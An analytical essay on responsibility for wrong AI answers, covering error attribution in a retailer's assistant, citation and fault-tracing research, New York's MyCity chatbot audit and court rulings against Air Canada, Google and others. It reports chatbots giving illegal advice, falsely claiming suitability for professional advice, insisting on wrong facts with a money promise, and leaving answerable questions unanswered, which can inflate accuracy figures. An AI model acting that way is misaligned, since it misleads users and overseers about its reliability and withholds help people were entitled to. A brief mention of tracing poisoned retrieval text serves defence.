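In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognize the pedestrian, and that the Volvo's own safety features were switched off while Uber's software was driving.

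Elish doesn't deny that the plant's operators made mistakes, or that the driver may have been looking at her phone. She chose her cases to illustrate a pattern, so they can't show how common it is.

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four invented cases, such as a fake kidnapping staged with a cloned voice. Participants divided the fault in percentages among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system itself, and 36% of them blamed the AI. After being told that an AI system is not a legal person, everyone divided the fault again without it. In 27 to 73% of the cases where someone had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user.

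The participants judged alone and online, and did not deliberate as a jury would. Still, the result suggests that when a manager says "the AI got it wrong", part of the blame may shift to the agent who repeated the answer, or to the customer who "should have checked the website", because nobody can discipline the assistant.

### Dividing errors by kind

None of the five should answer for everything, so a company could divide errors by kind.

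| Error | Retailer's example | Who answers for it internally |
|---|---|---|
| Source error | The handbook gives 60 days for a kettle sold on 10 March | Policy author, as owner of the rule |
| Retrieval error | The search fetches the warranty passage for a customer who has changed her mind | AI team |
| Generation error | The model invents a 45-day period for loyalty members | AI team, with the supplier |

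Each party can prevent the errors in its own row more easily than the others. The AI team and the supplier share the last row because the AI team chose the model and wrote its instructions, but only the supplier can change the product. Their contract should therefore state how quickly the supplier must investigate a reported fault.

One person, perhaps the head of customer service, should answer to the customer in every case, because a customer like the kettle buyer doesn't care whether the fault was in a PDF or a search setting. That person would apologize, refund the postage and have the AI team suspend the passage before anyone has worked out which row applies.

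To choose the row, the retailer can give a colleague who doesn't know the return rules the exact passages the model received. If she answers correctly, the model made a generation error. If she doesn't, she reads the full documents in the corpus and tries again. If she is now correct, the search or the chunking lost something. If she is still wrong, the documents themselves need repair.

Responsibility is harder to assign when two rules are both valid. Suppose the software splits the corrected handbook between its two return periods, and the assistant tells the toaster buyer he has only 30 days. The colleague would get this wrong from the single passage but right from the whole page, so under the division by kind the AI team has to answer for the error. But the policy author could have prevented it just as easily by putting the sale date and the time limit in one sentence, so both should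 change what they do.

The old handbook is a worse problem because nobody was clearly responsible for it. The policy author owned the return rule, but the handbook had dozens of others, and some may have had no owner. A sensible default is that whoever adds a document to the index answers for it until somebody else accepts ownership. This gives the AI team a good reason to refuse documents without owners. It might refuse too many, leaving the customer with a gift receipt without an answer, so the head of customer service should be able to overrule the team.

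Copying can also put the blame on the wrong person. When a colleague turned an agent's email template into a help article, she became the named author of a wrong source and the person closest to the error, though she had copied the mistake from the assistant. She should correct the article, but the retailer should count the error against whoever answered for the original.

### Tracing an answer to a passage

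A company can divide errors by kind only if it can find out what caused each one. The citations that many assistants show are weak evidence of the cause. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls a citation faithful only if the model used the cited document to construct its answer. Nobody can tell from the text alone whether it did, because a model can produce the same words from its training. Citations can also be imprecise: in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026), models reliably cited the right document but had trouble pinpointing the passage. *CiteVQA* (2026) tested 20 models and gave credit only when both the answer and the evidence for it were right. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 76.0. Most of the models' citation failures pointed to the wrong page or the wrong part of a page.

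Another method is to remove passages and see whether the answer changes. The simplest version removes one passage at a time, but this fails in the retailer's case. The model received three handbook passages with the old rule and one passage from the returns page. If it answers "60 days" whenever at least one handbook passage is present, removing any single passage won't change the answer, so the test won't identify any of the handbook passages as a cause.

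*ContextCite* (2024) avoids this by removing random combinations of sources, measuring how likely the model is to give its original answer each time, and fitting a simple formula that assigns each source a weight. *SelfCite* (2025) describes these steps. The retailer's four passages can be kept or removed in 16 combinations. "60 days" appears in every combination that includes a particular handbook passage and in three-quarters of those without it, because one of the other two is usually still there. Each handbook passage therefore gets a weight of about 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, and the returns page gets 0. A long document has too many combinations to test them all, but *ContextCite* outperformed the methods it was compared with after only 32 random removals.

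Removing passages shows which ones caused an answer, but not whether the answer was wrong. The toaster buyer's correct answer of "60 days" would produce the same weights.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, search the whole corpus, including passages the model never received. Their method, RAGOrigin, starts from a question and an answer that a user has reported as wrong. It ranks all passages by similarity to the question and gives them to the model in groups of five. It stops once half of the groups no longer reproduce the wrong answer. It then scores each passage in those groups:

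**Responsibility = (similarity to the question + relevance + influence on the wrong answer) / 3**

Relevance measures how well a second model can predict the question from the passage, and influence measures how likely that model is to give the wrong answer when given the passage. The software puts all three scores on a common scale, averages them, sorts the passages into two clusters, and treats the higher-scoring cluster as the cause of the error.

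RAGOrigin identified the texts responsible for errors more accurately than rival methods across 15 kinds of attack. But Zhang and colleagues designed it for text planted by an attacker, and they assume that users report errors honestly. Even an honest store clerk who learned the old rule might report a correct "30 days" as wrong, and the method would then probably identify the returns page as the source of the error.

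Tracing an error is much harder when an AI agent searches several times before it answers. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) planted a fault at a known step, let the agent carry on, and tested whether several tracing methods could find that step. One question asked who was president of the country that had set up a truth commission with Satyo Husodo's country of birth. The agent had to find Indonesia first, then East Timor, then the president. The researchers replaced "East Timor" with "Chris Harrison" in the second step's documents, and the agent failed to name the president. Only one of the five tracing methods correctly picked step two. Two picked step one, one picked step three, and one picked the final answer.

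When the planted fault was obvious, such as an empty search result, the two better methods found the right step in 25 to 48% of failures at steps two and three. When the fault was a wrong fact planted at step two, a language model acting as judge found the step in 49% of 51 failures. Repairing one step at a time and checking whether the answer improved found it in 59%, but the difference is not statistically significant. A third method scored 91% on obvious faults at step one, but only because it picked step one almost every time.

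These figures probably overstate how well the methods work, because the researchers gave them the correct answer in advance. Leung and colleagues likewise gave their automated judge the correct answer before it sorted errors by kind. A company has that answer only after the rule's owner supplies it. The agents also ran on small models, and stronger models may leave clearer traces. For now, a retailer whose assistant makes one search per question can usually find the responsible passage from its logs. A company whose agents take many steps should expect some errors it cannot assign, and decide beforehand who answers for them. The team that runs the agents is the natural choice, since it can make the agents keep better records.

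### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot in September 2023 to answer business owners' questions. It was part of MyCity, a portal meant to bring the city's services together. The city promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages", according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's AI service, and a private firm, Nuvalence, worked on it with the Department of Small Business Services.

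In March 2024 the nonprofit newsrooms The Markup and THE CITY reported that the chatbot was giving illegal advice. It told businesses they could take a cut of workers' tips and refuse cash, and told landlords they could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. Mayor Eric Adams kept it running and promised to fix the problems. The city changed the chatbot's page to tell users to "always double-check" the answers and not to treat them as legal or professional advice, but when a reporter asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes. The change to the page left the checking to shop owners, who were less able to do it than the city.

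In March 2025 the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, which ran MyCity, added articles from 311, the city's general information service. Auditors for the New York City Comptroller, an elected official who audits city agencies, then examined the whole project for the *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), published on 30 December. They asked the chatbot whether a restaurant could put its trash five feet from its property line. At first it replied that it had no information, but when they repeated the question it gave a detailed answer. Rewording a question, or typing "nyc" instead of "NYC", could also change the response. This inconsistency suggests a fault in the search or the model, because the city's pages are unlikely to have changed between attempts.

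Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 and rated 70 of the answers with a thumb up or down. Fifty of the 70 ratings, or 71%, were negative. The technology office replied that negative feedback was only about 2.25% of all responses. Both percentages are probably based on the same 50 negative ratings, since 50 is about 2.3% of 2,200.

Neither is a good measure of satisfaction. The auditors' figure covers only the 3% of users who rated an answer, and annoyed people may be more likely to do so. The city's figure counts everyone who did not rate an answer as satisfied. On these numbers alone, the true share of dissatisfied users could be from 2% to 99%.

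The two sides also disagreed about accuracy. In its reply, which the New York City Comptroller published with the audit, the technology office said the chatbot was over 95% accurate week after week, with almost no hallucinations. The auditors found that the office had divided by the number of questions and responses recorded, which was smaller than the number of questions asked. Dividing by the number asked gave an accuracy of 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025. The office had also left out answers it labeled "Room for Improvement".

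Suppose users send 1,000 messages, the system records responses to 920, and 880 of those responses are accurate. The chatbot is then 96% accurate by the city's method and 88% by the auditors'. The city was right to exclude the other 80 messages if they were blank, but they count as failures if they were questions that got no reply.

Refusals also make the figures harder to interpret. In its own review, the office found that the chatbot had left unanswered 23 of 48 questions it should have answered, including one about who the mayor was. A refusal makes no false claim, so a chatbot that refuses more often can score higher on accuracy while becoming less useful. The definition of a hallucination also affected the figures, because it covered any answer that drew on material outside the two approved collections, as well as false or fabricated responses. A true answer from another city website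 would count as a hallucination, while one that accurately repeated an outdated page might not.

The auditors made seven recommendations, and the technology office disagreed with all of them. Only one was specifically about the chatbot, and it called for structured tests to find inaccurate and inconsistent answers. The office said it already did such testing and gave the auditors a one-page summary of a 2023 test, which the auditors considered to have too little detail to assess.

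The wider project also involved many people and companies. The office had spent more than $100 million on MyCity through over 120 agreements with about 50 vendors. When the auditors asked for a list of project managers and their duties, they received generic role descriptions. The office replied that each contract had a city project manager, that at least 15 people had worked in such roles, and that the auditors had never asked for a count.

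Nobody settled the dispute over accuracy. In January 2026, while listing ways to close a $12 billion budget gap, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at about half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that a member of his transition team had read the newsrooms' coverage and suggested the cut. By 4 February the city had taken the chatbot down and posted on its page that the "beta test has ended".

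The city never established whether the chatbot had failed, by how much, or who was at fault. Nobody had agreed on a measure before the launch, so each office could defend its own figures. The office that ran the chatbot also produced its accuracy reports. The auditors were independent, but they arrived two years later and tested only a limited number of questions themselves. Journalists' reporting and a budget shortfall eventually prompted the action that an accuracy threshold should have triggered.

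The retailer could avoid this by writing down the measure before its assistant launches. For example, each month someone outside the AI team could draw 200 customer questions at random, score the replies against answers the policy author has approved, and count refusals separately. If the true accuracy were 95%, a sample of 200 would usually come within about three percentage points of it, close enough to distinguish 95% from 85%. The retailer would also have to decide in advance what to do if accuracy falls below, say, 90%, and who has the authority to switch the assistant off.

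## Whom have courts held responsible for wrong answers?

However the retailer's managers divide the blame for the 60-day answer, the kettle buyer will want to know whether the company owes her anything. No court seems to have decided a case quite like hers. Courts and tribunals in Canada and Germany have ordered companies to pay for wrong AI answers or to stop giving them, while courts in China and the United States have rejected some similar claims.

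### The refund that Air Canada's chatbot offered

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people traveling because of a death in the family. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, the chatbot answered that passengers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the date on their ticket. The answer linked to a page on the same website, and that page ruled out applications after the trip.

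Moffatt bought full-price tickets in both directions and applied for the refund on 17 November. Air Canada refused. In February 2023 an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that it had also linked to the correct page.

The tribunal treated the claim as one of *negligent misrepresentation*. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading and carelessly made, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that a company is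 responsible for everything on its website, whether the information comes from a fixed page or a chatbot.

Nobody established why the chatbot was wrong, because Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how it worked. Someone may have written the 90-day sentence years earlier and never updated it, which would make it a source error like the retailer's. A hand-written script is quite likely, because the conversation took place a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT, but a language model could also have invented the rule. The tribunal did not need to settle this to find that the airline had not taken reasonable care.

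The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. The damages should have been C$670.88, but the tribunal made two C$10 errors, both of which reduced the award. The two tickets cost C$1,640.36 together, not C$1,630.36, and the reduced fare to Toronto with charges and tax comes to C$464.23, not C$474.23. The order is still authoritative.

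The damages were meant to put Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the wrong information. By that measure, the kettle buyer would get very little. She asked on 20 April, 11 days after her return period had ended, so the wrong answer cost her only the postage. A customer who bought a kettle on the same day but asked on 5 April would have a better claim. If she was told she had until 9 May and therefore waited past 9 April, she lost the chance of a refund because of the wrong answer.

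The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind courts. Air Canada also defended itself poorly, relying on terms in its tariff (its contract with passengers) without producing them. A company with better evidence might do better, though probably not by arguing that its chatbot is a separate legal entity.

### Google and the two publishers

Air Canada's chatbot misstated the airline's own rule. The question of responsibility was harder in Google's case, because its AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, draw on other people's web pages.

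On 20 January 2026, someone searched Google for the name of a Munich publisher's online shop and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview began with "Yes" and described the shop as well known for dubious business practices. It also described subscription traps and frequent name changes, and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. The system had mixed in information about other companies. The overview's first source, a law firm's warning about one of those companies, did not mention the publisher.

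On 28 May, a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop making most of these claims about the publisher and a related company (LG München I, 2026, case 26 O 869/26). Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation and has to pay 80% of the costs. The court decided in summary proceedings, where a sworn statement can be enough evidence. It had a sworn statement denying any link to the other companies, and Google offered nothing substantial against it.

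German courts generally hold a search engine liable for other people's pages only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, reasoned that people need search engines to use the internet, and that a duty to check every page would cripple them. The Munich judges declined to extend this rule to AI Overviews. They held that an overview has its own wording and structure, that only Google controls the algorithms behind it, and that people can find their way around the internet without it.

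The judges treated the connection between the publishers and the other companies as Google's own statement, mainly because none of the linked pages connected them. Otherwise, they argued, the publishers would have had no effective remedy. The publishers could not sue the websites, which had never made the claim, and Google would have had to act only if the violation was obvious.

Google attributed some of the difficulty to the publishers' failure to explain what was wrong. The publishers' lawyers wrote on 2 February, and Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address. The lawyers then used Google's online form. A search on 10 February still produced a similar overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The judges considered whether the duty to check a statement might begin only with a complaint, but did not need to decide, because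 Google had received two.

The court also refused two of the publishers' requests. It rejected one because, it said, neither overview contained the phrase about selling subscriptions dubiously and collecting debts. But the first overview, as the judgment reproduces it, ends with that phrase almost word for word.

*German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reported on 12 June that the ruling was not final and that Google would appeal. No appeal decision seems to have appeared since.

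### Other German rulings

German courts had already ruled on similar cases in September 2025. On 10 September, the Regional Court of Frankfurt ruled on a challenge by plastic surgeons to an AI Overview about a medical procedure. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, the court dismissed the claim because the answer was not false when read in full, but accepted that Google could be liable for an objectively incorrect one. On 23 September, the Regional Court of Hamburg applied the law on personality rights, which protects reputation, to a statement that a chatbot had invented. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* lists both decisions as part of a growing agreement among German courts.

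On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held a cosmetic clinic, Aesthetify, responsible for false answers from its website chatbot, which made appointments and answered questions. The chatbot had described the clinic's two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery and in aesthetic medicine, titles that neither doctor held (Eckert, *Liability for AI*, 2026). A consumer association sued, and the court ordered the clinic to stop. According to Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*, the court attributed the answers to the clinic as its own conduct. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) notes that the court rejected a defense like Air Canada's, that the chatbot is a third party.

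The Hamm ruling is not final either, and the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. Vetrugno expects the federal judges to revisit to whom an AI system's statements should be attributed. But they could uphold the ruling without settling Google's case, because a clinic should know its own doctors' qualifications, while Google can't know the business practices of every company on the web.

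The newest ruling, by the Regional Court of Aachen, became public in October 2026. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the case of a doctor about whom Google's AI Mode gave false information. When somebody searched for his name together with the German word for suspension from duty, it generated an answer attributing to him a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits, all of which concerned another former university professor. A colleague told the doctor on 28 August, and he wrote to Google that day. Google replied that it would take no action, and a lawyer's letter on 15 September didn't help. The court then banned the false claims in a preliminary injunction, as *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* (Schebitz, 2026) reported on 8 October.

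On 1 June, four days after the Munich judgment, the Regional Court Berlin II took a different view and rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI search summaries. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) explains that the Berlin judges thought Google supplied only the technical framework and that users would understand the text as a summary of other websites. The law firm considers this view closer to how AI search works in practice.

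The two outcomes are compatible, because a statement can be Google's own without being its advertising. The reasons are harder to reconcile, because the Munich judges thought readers would take an overview as a complete answer, while the Berlin judges thought readers would look past it to the sources. Neither court appears to have tested its assumption on readers, although that would be fairly easy.

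### Claims that failed

A Chinese student asked a chatbot about a university campus and got inaccurate information. When the student corrected it, the chatbot insisted it was right and promised 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it was wrong. The student sued for the money. Cai reports in *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* that the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim. The court held that an AI system is not a legal person, so its promise did not bind the provider. It also held that a chatbot is a service, not a product subject to strict liability, so the provider is liable only if it is at fault. It found no fault, because the provider had warned users about the system's limits and had taken measures against invented answers. The student had also shown no actual harm.

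Air Canada treated its chatbot as a separate legal entity to escape liability for what it told a customer. The Hangzhou court held that a chatbot is not a legal entity at all, so its promise did not bind the provider. Moffatt's claim did not depend on whether a chatbot can make a promise, because it was for money lost through misleading information, whereas the student in the Hangzhou case had lost nothing.

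In the United States, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit and received an answer that falsely described the complaint as accusing Walters of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial because Riehl had been warned that ChatGPT could be wrong and did not believe the claim, the court found no negligence, and Walters could not show any damage.

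The next American case may turn out differently. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google for $15 million over false statements by its AI tools, and Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Google failed in July to have the case dismissed. Starbuck is trying to prove *actual malice*, meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored whether they were true. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, calls his theory "sensational", and the article's subtitle describes a chatbot that "allegedly rats out its maker". If the theory relies on the chatbot's own account of Google's conduct, it has a weakness, because a system that invents facts about Starbuck could also invent facts about Google.

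In a pending California case, a Florida pastor alleges that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). If he can prove that, OpenAI won't be able to rely on a lack of harm, which helped the companies in the Hangzhou and Walters cases.

The German and Hangzhou rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. Under German law, as the Munich judges noted, a person can ask a court to stop a false statement without showing that the speaker was at fault. The Chinese student, Walters and Moffatt all sought money. A company that has taken every reasonable precaution might therefore owe no damages and still have to stop its system from repeating the error.

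### The cases by kind of error

In four of these six cases, the cause of the error is at least partly clear.

| Case | Wrong answer | Probable kind of error | Who had to answer for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt | Refund available after travel | Unknown | Air Canada, as deployer |
| Hamm | Specialist titles the doctors did not hold | Generation error | The clinic, as deployer |
| Munich | Publishers tied to other firms' alleged scams | Retrieval and generation errors | Google, as provider and deployer |
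| Aachen | Another professor's conviction | Retrieval and generation errors | Google, as provider and deployer |
| Hangzhou | Wrong facts about a campus | Unknown | Nobody |
| Walters | Accusation missing from the lawsuit | Generation error | Nobody |

In the Munich case, the search retrieved an article about the wrong company, and the model then connected it to the publishers. The Hamm entry is less certain, because the chatbot would have given the same answer if an advertising text had called the doctors specialists.

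Where claimants won, courts held the company that offered the system to the public responsible for its wrong answers. Claimants did not have to identify which document, search setting or model was at fault, which is fair because outsiders have no way to find out. These rulings do not settle whether the company can recover its loss from the software supplier, and they do not address how it divides responsibility among its staff.

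### When the answer repeats a wrong source

None of these rulings clearly decides the retailer's case, in which the system accurately repeated a document that was wrong. The outcome probably depends on whose document it was.

Under the reasoning in *Moffatt*, a company is almost certainly responsible when the document is its own. The tribunal held the airline responsible for both its fixed pages and its chatbot, so an airline probably could not avoid responsibility by showing that the chatbot had copied one of the airline's own outdated pages. Similarly, the retailer wrote the handbook and put it in the index, so blaming the handbook would in effect be admitting that it had not kept its documents up to date.

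Responsibility is harder to assign when an error may come from other people's documents, and the Munich judgment comes closest to dealing with that case. Some claims in the overview, such as that the publisher could not be reached by phone and demanded money from customers who had already paid, may have come from customer reviews, and Google produced reviews with similar complaints. The judges still banned the claims, for two reasons. The claims were so damaging that Google had to show they were probably true, and a few reviews by unknown users did not show that. Google had also phrased the claims itself, and no review contained them in that form.

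The judgment leaves open whether Google would be liable if an overview quoted a false review word for word and linked to it. The demand for evidence of truth would still apply, but the argument based on Google's own phrasing would not.

If a newspaper wrongly reported that a shop had gone bankrupt, and a Google AI overview repeated the report accurately, two of the Munich arguments would lose much of their force. The shop could sue the newspaper, so it would have a remedy. Google could also compare the overview with the source, as the judges expected, and would find that they match. Google would have a good case for saying, as it told The Decoder for *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), that its overviews "reflect the information that exists on the web". But the overview would still be in Google's words and under its control, which were also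 reasons for the Munich decision.

A complaint would probably change the position. Once the shop has shown Google that the report is false, checking the answer only against the newspaper is no longer a serious check. A fair rule would give the operator some time to investigate and then hold it responsible if it kept repeating the error, but no court has yet adopted that rule for an answer that accurately repeats its source.

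### Disclaimers, links and the duty to check

Companies have relied on warnings with mixed success. General warnings helped the provider in the Hangzhou case and OpenAI in *Walters*, but nobody in either case had proved a loss, and Riehl had not believed the answer. The warnings might not have been enough if someone had lost money or a job. In the Munich case, the overview was labeled as AI-generated, but the judges found no indication in the text that it might be unreliable.

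A warning also reaches only the people who read it. The doctor in Aachen was not using AI Mode when it linked him to a conviction, so a notice to the searcher could not make him accept the risk. A defense based on a warning is therefore stronger against a user who relied on an answer than against a third party whose reputation the answer damaged.

Google argued in a Munich court that users know not to trust AI answers blindly and can follow the links. The judges replied that a newspaper remains liable for a misleading headline even if the article corrects it. They added that an overview would lose much of its value if users had to check every link. This is a strong objection to disclaimers in general, because a company that advertises its assistant as a quick way to get answers can't easily argue in court that customers should have checked them.

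Linking to the correct page did not help Air Canada. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of its website against another, or know which part to believe. Linked sources also do not always support the answer. The Decoder cites an analysis by the AI company Oumi, which found that 91% of AI Overviews were correct, but the linked sources did not support 56% of the correct ones.

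When the source itself is wrong, checking the link doesn't expose the error, because the source agrees with the answer. The kettle buyer could discover the mistake only by also finding the returns page, and then she would have to guess which page was current. The retailer could have discovered it much more easily, since it had made the change itself.

Users still have some duty to check. Moffatt had to show that relying on the chatbot was reasonable, and it would not have been if an employee had already explained the rule. If the kettle buyer's receipt said "30 days" in large print, the retailer could fairly ask why she believed the assistant. Hardly anyone could reasonably rely on a chatbot's promise to pay 100,000 yuan.

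Correcting the answer does not necessarily end a case. Google argued that the disputed text no longer appeared, and later overviews distinguished the publisher from the dubious company. The Munich judges still saw a risk of repetition, because Google had given no binding undertaking and could not rule out that the system would produce the claims again.

A specific warning could work better than a general one, although these cases did not test this. The retailer's assistant might add, "The return period changed on 1 March, so please check the date on your receipt." Unlike a notice that AI can make mistakes, that would tell the customer what to check and why. But the retailer could write this warning only if someone there knew the rule had changed, and that person could have corrected the handbook instead.

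## What legal duties do suppliers and keepers of information have?

Courts usually get involved only after a wrong answer has lost somebody money or damaged their reputation. A few statutes apply earlier and require the people who supply or store information to check it, correct it and tell others about the correction. The most complete example is the US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which covers credit files. Nothing comparable seems to require a shop to maintain its handbook, though much of the Act's procedure would work there.

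### Credit files

American lenders, insurers and employers buy reports on people from credit bureaus, which compile them from data that banks, card companies and debt collectors supply. The Fair Credit Reporting Act sets separate duties for the suppliers, the bureaus and the users of the reports.

*Compliance procedures*, the text of the US law on govinfo, requires a bureau to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". A bureau can therefore produce a wrong report without breaking this rule if its procedures were reasonable. If a person asks, the bureau must show her what is in her file, where the information came from, and who obtained a report on her in the past year (two years for employers). It therefore has to keep records of both its sources and the recipients of its reports.

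Arrests, convictions and lawsuits can lose somebody a job, so bureaus have a stricter duty when they report them to employers. Govinfo's *Public record information for employment purposes* requires them either to notify the person at the time or to keep strict procedures to ensure that the information is complete and up to date. "Up to date" means that it matches the public record on the day of the report. A copy from last month is out of date if the court has since changed its entry. The rule does not prevent errors in the court record itself, because an accurate copy of a wrong record still counts as up to date.

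Under govinfo's *§ 1681s–2*, a supplier may not report information that it knows, or has reasonable cause to believe, is wrong. It must also promptly correct earlier reports that it finds are wrong. The ban does not apply to a supplier that clearly gives people an address for complaints, but such a supplier must stop reporting an item once somebody has written to that address about it and the item is wrong.

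A lender that turns down an applicant because of a credit report must tell her so, name the bureau, and explain that she can get a free copy and dispute it. Unlike Dutch officials who use public registers, the lender doesn't have to check the report or tell the bureau about a suspected error, so the law relies on the applicant to notice errors.

Her complaint starts a procedure with deadlines, which govinfo's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* sets out:

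1. The bureau passes the dispute to the supplier within five business days.
2. Both investigate within 30 days, or up to 45 if the applicant sends more relevant information in that time.
3. If the item is wrong, incomplete or impossible to verify, the bureau corrects or deletes it. The supplier reports any error it finds to the other nationwide bureaus.
4. The bureau may restore a deleted item only if the supplier certifies that it is complete and accurate, and it must then tell the applicant within five business days.
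5. If she asks, the bureau notifies anyone she names who received the item in the past six months, or in the past two years for employment.

If the investigation doesn't settle the dispute, the person who raised it can add a short statement to their file, and later reports must normally mark the item as disputed.

The retailer could copy this division of work.

| Role | Credit reporting | The retailer | Duty it could copy |
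|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Bank | Policy author | Withdraw a rule from use once it has changed |
| Compiler | Credit bureau | AI team | Remove passages that nobody can verify |
| User | Lender | Warehouse | Tell the customer which document a refusal is based on |

The most useful feature of the credit rule is that an item must be removed if nobody can verify it. The old handbook had no clear steward, so a complaint about it might have gone unanswered for weeks. The rule would have required the AI team to remove the passage at the deadline, even if nobody replied. But 30 days is too long for an assistant. At 24 wrong answers a day, it would give another 720 in that time, and the law does not require a bureau to withhold a disputed item while it investigates.

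Individuals can enforce only some of these duties. A person can't sue a bank for sending wrong data to the bureau, because only public authorities enforce that duty. She can sue if the bank neglects its duties after the bureau has passed on her dispute. This protects banks from being sued over every honest mistake, but it leaves most of the work of finding errors to the people harmed by them.

### Personal data in Europe

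The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to nearly every organization that keeps data about people. Article 5 requires such data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The organization must also be able to show that it complies, which ISW Legal's *Principles relating to processing of personal data* lists under accountability. Article 16 gives people the right to have wrong data about them corrected "without undue delay", as quoted in ISW Legal's *Right to rectification*.

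PANELFIT's *Related articles and recitals*, guidance from a European research project, explains that an organization may have to restrict its use of disputed data while it checks who is right. This suits an AI assistant better than the American rule, because the disputed item goes out of use before the organization decides.

Under Article 19 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679*, 2016), an organization that corrects a person's data must notify everyone it disclosed the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It must also tell the person who those recipients are if asked. An American credit bureau has to notify past recipients only if the person requests it and names them.

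If the retailer's order system has the wrong purchase date for the kettle buyer, she can demand a correction under the GDPR. The retailer must then pass the correction on to the outside companies that received the date, such as the software supplier that hosts its index. She has no such right over the sentence "Customers may return any item within 60 days", because it isn't about her. Among the German claimants, the doctor in Aachen could invoke the GDPR against false statements about him, but the Munich publishers could not, because they are companies and the GDPR protects only natural persons.

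A company can fulfill this duty much more easily for personal data in a corpus than for a fact in a model's weights.

### Why these laws stop at people

The American law's purpose clause, published on govinfo, refers to fairness and "a respect for the consumer's right to privacy". Congress was concerned with people who had never seen the files strangers used to judge them. The GDPR also starts from the rights of the person the data describes.

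There is probably a practical reason too. A person usually knows whether she missed a loan payment, and she has a strong motive to object if her file is wrong. General facts have no one in that position. Thousands of customers may read a wrong return period without any of them knowing it is wrong, and it may take a laboratory test to find out whether a kettle's lining is safe.

A legal duty to be accurate about everything would also make courts judge the accuracy of every textbook and newspaper. People injured by wrong information have therefore had to rely on more general laws. Some argued that the information was a defective product, like a kettle with a faulty switch. This would let them use *strict liability*, under which a manufacturer pays for injuries caused by a defect even if it was careful.

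### Charts, mushrooms and horseradish

American courts have applied product liability to aeronautical charts. Jeppesen, a chart publisher, turned the government's written procedures for approaching airports into drawings for pilots. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), which followed a crash near Las Vegas, a federal appeals court upheld a finding that a chart was defective even though its figures were correct. The chart's view from above covered 15 miles and its side view covered 3, but both appeared to have the same scale. In *Saloomey v. Jeppesen* (1983), which involved a chart that wrongly showed a full instrument landing system at a West Virginia airport, another federal appeals court held that mass-produced charts are products, not services.

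*Brocklesby v. United States* (1985) is the closest case to an AI assistant repeating an error from its source. A cargo plane crashed into a mountain in Alaska while its crew was following a Jeppesen chart that accurately showed a faulty government procedure. The appeals court still upheld the verdict against Jeppesen. It reasoned that the company had made a new product out of the government's text and could have detected the error and asked the government to correct it.

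The same court set a limit in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had chosen using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. The court refused to treat the book's content as a product, because strict liability for ideas could discourage people from publishing them. It compared a chart to a compass, and the mushroom book to a book about using a compass. It also held that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts.

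This distinction is weaker than it looks, because the two mushroom hunters also used the book as an instrument. They compared what they had picked with its descriptions and acted on the result, much as a pilot acts on a chart. In 1998 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence US courts, preferred to treat wrong charts as misrepresentation, the ground on which Moffatt won against Air Canada.

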